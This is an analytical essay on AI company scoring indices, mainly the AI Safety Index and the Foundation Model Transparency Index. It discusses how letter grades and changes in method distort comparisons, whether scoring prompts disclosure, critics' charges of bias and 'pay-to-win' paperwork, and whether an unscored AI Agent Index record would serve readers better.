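Letter grades lose further information. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that earns a C+, and Future of Life Institute gives the company a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as good as Z.ai's in all six domains and better in governance, yet Z.ai ranks higher by 0.01 because the averages behind the letters differ.

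A total score can also reflect the values of the organisation that produced it. One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists that statement among the institute's own projects. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The reviewers may give these indicators little weight, but a company that manages its risks well could still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

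### Do companies disclose more when someone scores them?

The transparency index provides the best evidence on this question because it has three editions. Its averages seem to show that companies became much more open in 2024 and then lost most of that gain.

| Edition | Companies or groups scored | Average | Highest score | Who prepared the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
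| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The developers |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The rise in 2024 was at least partly real. The indicators stayed the same, and according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all eight developers in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. Changes in the list of developers therefore explain little of the 21-point rise. The change in data collection explains much more, because developers could now earn points for information they first published in their reports to the index.

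The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They did so because the researchers asked, which is good evidence that an index can increase disclosure. Some of the information was fairly trivial, since several companies only clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

It is unclear whether the score mattered or whether asking would have been enough. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers contacted by the transparency index (74%) submitted a report, which takes weeks to prepare. The AI Agent Index, which gives no scores, only asked developers to check a draft, and 23% responded. That suggests a score gives companies a reason to reply, but the two projects contacted different companies. The effect may also fade. In 2025, only 7 of 23 companies (30%) agreed to submit a report to the transparency index, and one that declined said its team was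 too busy.

#### Why the average fell in 2025

The researchers changed almost everything between the second and third editions, so the fall in the score from 58 to 41 doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed.

The indicators became harder. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised after initial training.

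The index also covered different companies in 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new, and they averaged about 22 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, which would remove nearly half the fall. This calculation doesn't account for the five developers from 2024 that left the index.

The way the data were collected probably lowered the average too. The seven companies that submitted reports averaged about 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged about 25. More open companies may be more willing to take part, so the missing reports may not explain the whole difference. But outside researchers do miss information. For those six companies, Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for information. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human researchers had overlooked, and for eight it missed material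 that they had found.

Some companies do seem to have become less open. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but it had stopped submitting reports. Meta's fell by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, although both submitted reports in both years. The harder indicators could explain part of even these falls, so stronger evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing a particular item. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

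Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frontier labs are disclosing less. It comes from the same university and may draw on the same scores, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Some disclosures also improved in 2025. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were meeting a commitment to protect their models from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described such protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so the proportions aren't directly comparable.

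#### Pressure from grades

The AI Safety Index explicitly aims at "creating reputational pressure", according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. Its grades are easy to report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the result for each of the top three companies in one sentence.

There is less evidence that this pressure works. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were also approaching. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause development, despite the prospect of another round of grades. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer to this edition, so a small change in a company's grade doesn't necessarily mean its conduct changed.

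Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. If the researchers are right, scoring could improve the worst disclosure without producing much good disclosure.

### The dispute over the transparency index

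The first edition drew a detailed critique within the month. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert et al. (2023) argued that the index mainly measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith", which a checklist can't easily measure.

Critics had a strong example in GPT-4. OpenAI had refused to disclose the model's size, architecture or training method, yet the index gave GPT-4 half the points in the categories for methods and basic model information. The critics, writing on EleutherAI's blog, calculated that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data was worth only three of the 100 points.

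The index's researchers replied that a developer that releases its weights can score on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though its weights were not released. The critics seem to be right, because those five points don't reward openness if a closed model can also earn them.

#### Open developers and research projects

The critics also argued that the index was biased against open models. They focused on BLOOM-Z, a research model that anyone could download, and thought more than ten indicators didn't apply to it. One was the number of people the model affected, which its makers couldn't know without tracking everyone who had downloaded it. Others concerned the storage and sale of user data. The index's researchers replied that they would award those points if a developer stated that it did neither. The critics thought it unreasonable to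 expect a research group to anticipate and deny everything somebody might ask about.

They rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%, while the highest score in the official ranking was 54. They acknowledge that they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, so their figure needs some caution. Open developers also did better than closed ones in the official results. On the indicators about how a model was built, open developers earned 53% of the points on average, compared with 9% for closed developers. These made up almost a third of all indicators, so a closed company could also complain that the index was biased against it.

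The objection is therefore stronger for research projects than for open developers in general. The 2025 edition includes only companies, on the grounds that non-profit and academic developers work differently. This largely concedes the critics' point. Open developers still averaged higher that year, at about 50 compared with 35, but without IBM their average would have been below 40.

An agent index that gave scores would face the same problem. The developer of an open-source agent that people run on their own computers may have no usage records to disclose, and a low score for usage monitoring would penalise the developer for not watching users.

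#### Paperwork

The critics called the index a "pay-to-win game" because large companies could hire staff to write a document for every indicator. The 2025 results partly support this. Wan and colleagues accept that the scores depend considerably on the effort companies put into their reports. But Writer and AI21 Labs scored far higher than Google, which could afford a much larger staff, so a large staff isn't enough to score well.

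A more lasting problem is that a company can earn a point for disclosing a test even if the test was poor. An agent index that scored this way might give OpenAI a point for publishing that ChatGPT Agent resisted 67% of one kind of attack, and give a competitor the same point for publishing a perfect result on ten easy questions. Companies would lose no points for publishing bad results, which is an advantage, but an easy test would earn as much credit as a hard one.

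As EleutherAI points out, the researchers' own 2023 paper warned that companies could turn transparency into a game. The 2025 edition awards points for reproducible tests only if the company publishes the code and prompts, and IBM was the only company to do this for its risk tests. In response to two other requests, the researchers now report how much scores change after companies respond, and they let a company that rents its computers earn the point for energy use by naming the supplier that has the figures.

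### The case for an unscored record

Casper and colleagues declined to score agents partly because they expected developers to produce paperwork just to raise their scores. What happened with the transparency index suggests that this worry was reasonable, but also that scoring can lead companies to publish useful information.

A descriptive entry also lets readers judge the quality of a disclosure. Claude Code would get full marks on a count of filled safety fields, but readers can see from its entries that they rely on a model's system card. A mistake in an entry also does less damage without a score, because it can't change a product's ranking.

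But leaving out scores doesn't stop other people from making them. Anyone can count the filled safety fields, though that method would raise a product's score for having a recorded incident. If readers are going to rank the products anyway, the researchers could probably do it better.

Scoring also requires researchers to define what counts as a "yes". With those definitions, Wan and colleagues could measure agreement between two people working independently, which isn't possible with the AI Agent Index's free-text entries.

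The main drawback of an unscored record is that it is hard to use for readers with little time. A bank can pay someone to compare thirty products in 45 fields, but a travel agency with twelve employees probably can't. It may choose the best-known agent without any help from the index.

The AI Agent Index could reduce this drawback without publishing a total score. The researchers could add "yes", "no" or "no public information" to the most important fields, keep the full text next to each answer, and let readers filter the products or set their own weights. The travel agency could then search for agents that need approval before sending an email, have a way to stop a single run, and come from developers that have published their safety test results. It would see within a minute which agents, if any, meet all three conditions.
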